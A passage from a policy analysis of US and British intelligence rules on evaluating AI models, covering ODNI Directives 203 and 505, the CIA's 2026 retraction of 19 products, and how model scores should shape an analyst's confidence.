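The main law is section 3334m of Title 50, which PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* reproduces. A president can rescind a memorandum but not this law. Since December 2023 it has required the director of national intelligence to set minimum guidelines for evaluating AI models, including when to retrain or retire them, what to give an auditor and when to test them against deliberate attack. The director had a year to set the guidelines, and ODNI signed Directive 505 nearly four weeks after that deadline.

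The latest intelligence authorization act, passed in December 2025, added stronger duties. Every agency head must track and evaluate the performance of the agency's AI, whether bought or built. The chief AI officer must set testing standards in proportion to risk, with benchmarks for common uses such as "machine translation, object detection, and object recognition". Software does all three in the invented case. Congress did not name drafting or summarizing, which are harder to test because a draft has no single right answer. It also extended the director's policies, as far as possible, to public models that agencies host on classified systems, and ordered guidelines for removing the Chinese app DeepSeek from national security systems.

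None of this covers what an analyst should write. An agency could measure a detector's errors exactly, record them as the law requires, and still let the phrase "high-confidence detection" appear in an assessment.

AGORA's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024), some of the most detailed guidance on language models, covers how agencies acquire, modify and query them when the data may include information about Americans. It calls for lawyers to decide when a chatbot's answer counts as "collection", but does not address when an analyst should believe the answer. The June memorandum does not mention this guidance, so the guidance's status is uncertain too.

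### The British approach

The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, an office within the Joint Intelligence Organisation, sets British standards. Like the American standards, they use fixed terms for likelihood and a separate rating for analytic confidence, but they have no basis in a statute like the 2004 US law.

Hughes and colleagues recommended in 2024 that the British office write guidance on communicating uncertainty from AI. They wanted standard wording for AI's limitations and a threshold for telling decision-makers that analysts had used AI. The United States has a vague threshold, "substantially influenced", but no standard wording for the limitations. The British office does not seem to have published such guidance.

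### Enforcement and the 19 retractions

Agencies review their own products against Directive 203, and analysts can take complaints about bias or political pressure to an ombuds at ODNI. The public rarely sees the results of either. The main exception came on February 20, 2026, when the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 products. The agency said the products fell short of tradecraft standards and were not independent of political considerations.

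The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, the successor to the board that investigated the Soviet war scare, had picked the reports out of hundreds from the previous decade. Ratcliffe's deputy, Michael Ellis, led an internal review that reached the same conclusion. The CIA released redacted versions of three, on women in white extremist movements (2021), pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic (2020).

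It is open to dispute whether this was enforcement or political interference. In the CIA's favor, two reviews reached the same conclusion, and an agency has to withdraw bad papers for its standards to mean anything. Against it, the president appoints the board's members, Ellis works for Ratcliffe, and all three released papers deal with subjects on which American political parties are sharply divided. The announcement did not identify which tradecraft standard each paper had broken. It also cited "the President's expectations" of independence as a measure of the papers, which is an odd way to judge whether they were independent of politics. The 16 unreleased products might strengthen either case. A test would have been more convincing if reviewers had scored the 19 papers alongside others without knowing which ones the board had chosen.

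The three released papers predate the CIA's large-scale use of language models, so AI was almost certainly not the problem. The episode still helps show how the standards would work against an AI error. Enforcement came between four and eleven years after publication and required people to read hundreds of reports. If an image model turned out to be faulty, an agency would need to find every assessment that had relied on it. The registry could make this quick, but only if someone noticed the fault and each assessment recorded the model and version.

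### Questions that no public rule settles

Directive 203 lists several grounds for analytic confidence but does not explain where a model score belongs among them. An analyst might treat a high score as a sign of a good source and raise both the likelihood and the confidence level, counting the same evidence twice.

A better rule would base the likelihood on the model's score and the analyst's confidence on the model's test record. Suppose two models each give a site a score of 0.87 in a country where 1% of candidate sites are depots. Corrected for prevalence, either score implies about a 6% chance that the site is a depot. The agency has tested the first model on 300 ordinary sites in that country but has never tested the second one there. The analyst should have less confidence in the 6% estimate from the second model, because its false alarm rate in that country could easily be several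 times higher or lower than expected.

The public rules also leave open whether two models trained on similar images count as two sources, and whether a model must reach some minimum accuracy before it can support a key judgment. They don't require analysts to record their own view before seeing the software's output. Agencies may have secret or internal rules on these points. If so, outsiders can't judge them, and an analyst at one agency may not know what "high confidence" meant at another.

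### Would more rules slow useful adoption?

The first argument against adding rules is that they cause delay. If a detector finds depots that people miss, those depots stay hidden while the detector awaits approval. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argued that the 2024 memorandum had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". Ratcliffe said more generally in June that the CIA could not "afford to wait for a risk-free approach", as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*. Rules also become outdated quickly, and heavy ones can backfire. If using the agency's own model means filling in forms, an analyst may turn to a free public chatbot, which Directive 505 mostly exempts.

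These are good arguments against slow or vague rules, but weaker ones against rules that help an agency notice its mistakes. Ratcliffe plans to take risks and correct course, which works for a translation program whose errors a linguist spots the same day. A wrong judgment about a secret weapons program may stand for years, so the correction may come too late unless the agency has arranged in advance to test for errors.

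The work a rule requires also depends on whether it applies to each model or to each report. Suppose testing a detector on ordinary sites in a new country takes 400 hours. If analysts then handle 2,000 of its alerts, the test works out to 12 minutes per alert, and software can attach the resulting false alarm rate automatically. Requiring analysts to write a page on each alert would take far more time and probably teach readers less.

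The agencies' leaders have so far put speed first. In March 2026 ODNI was drafting a policy framework and standards to speed up the adoption of AI for cybersecurity and other purposes (Defense One, *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption*, 2026). In October the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, also took charge of AI policy at the White House (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). He can therefore revise Directives 203 and 505 while leading the administration's wider work on AI, which should make it easier to fill the gaps if he sees them as a problem.
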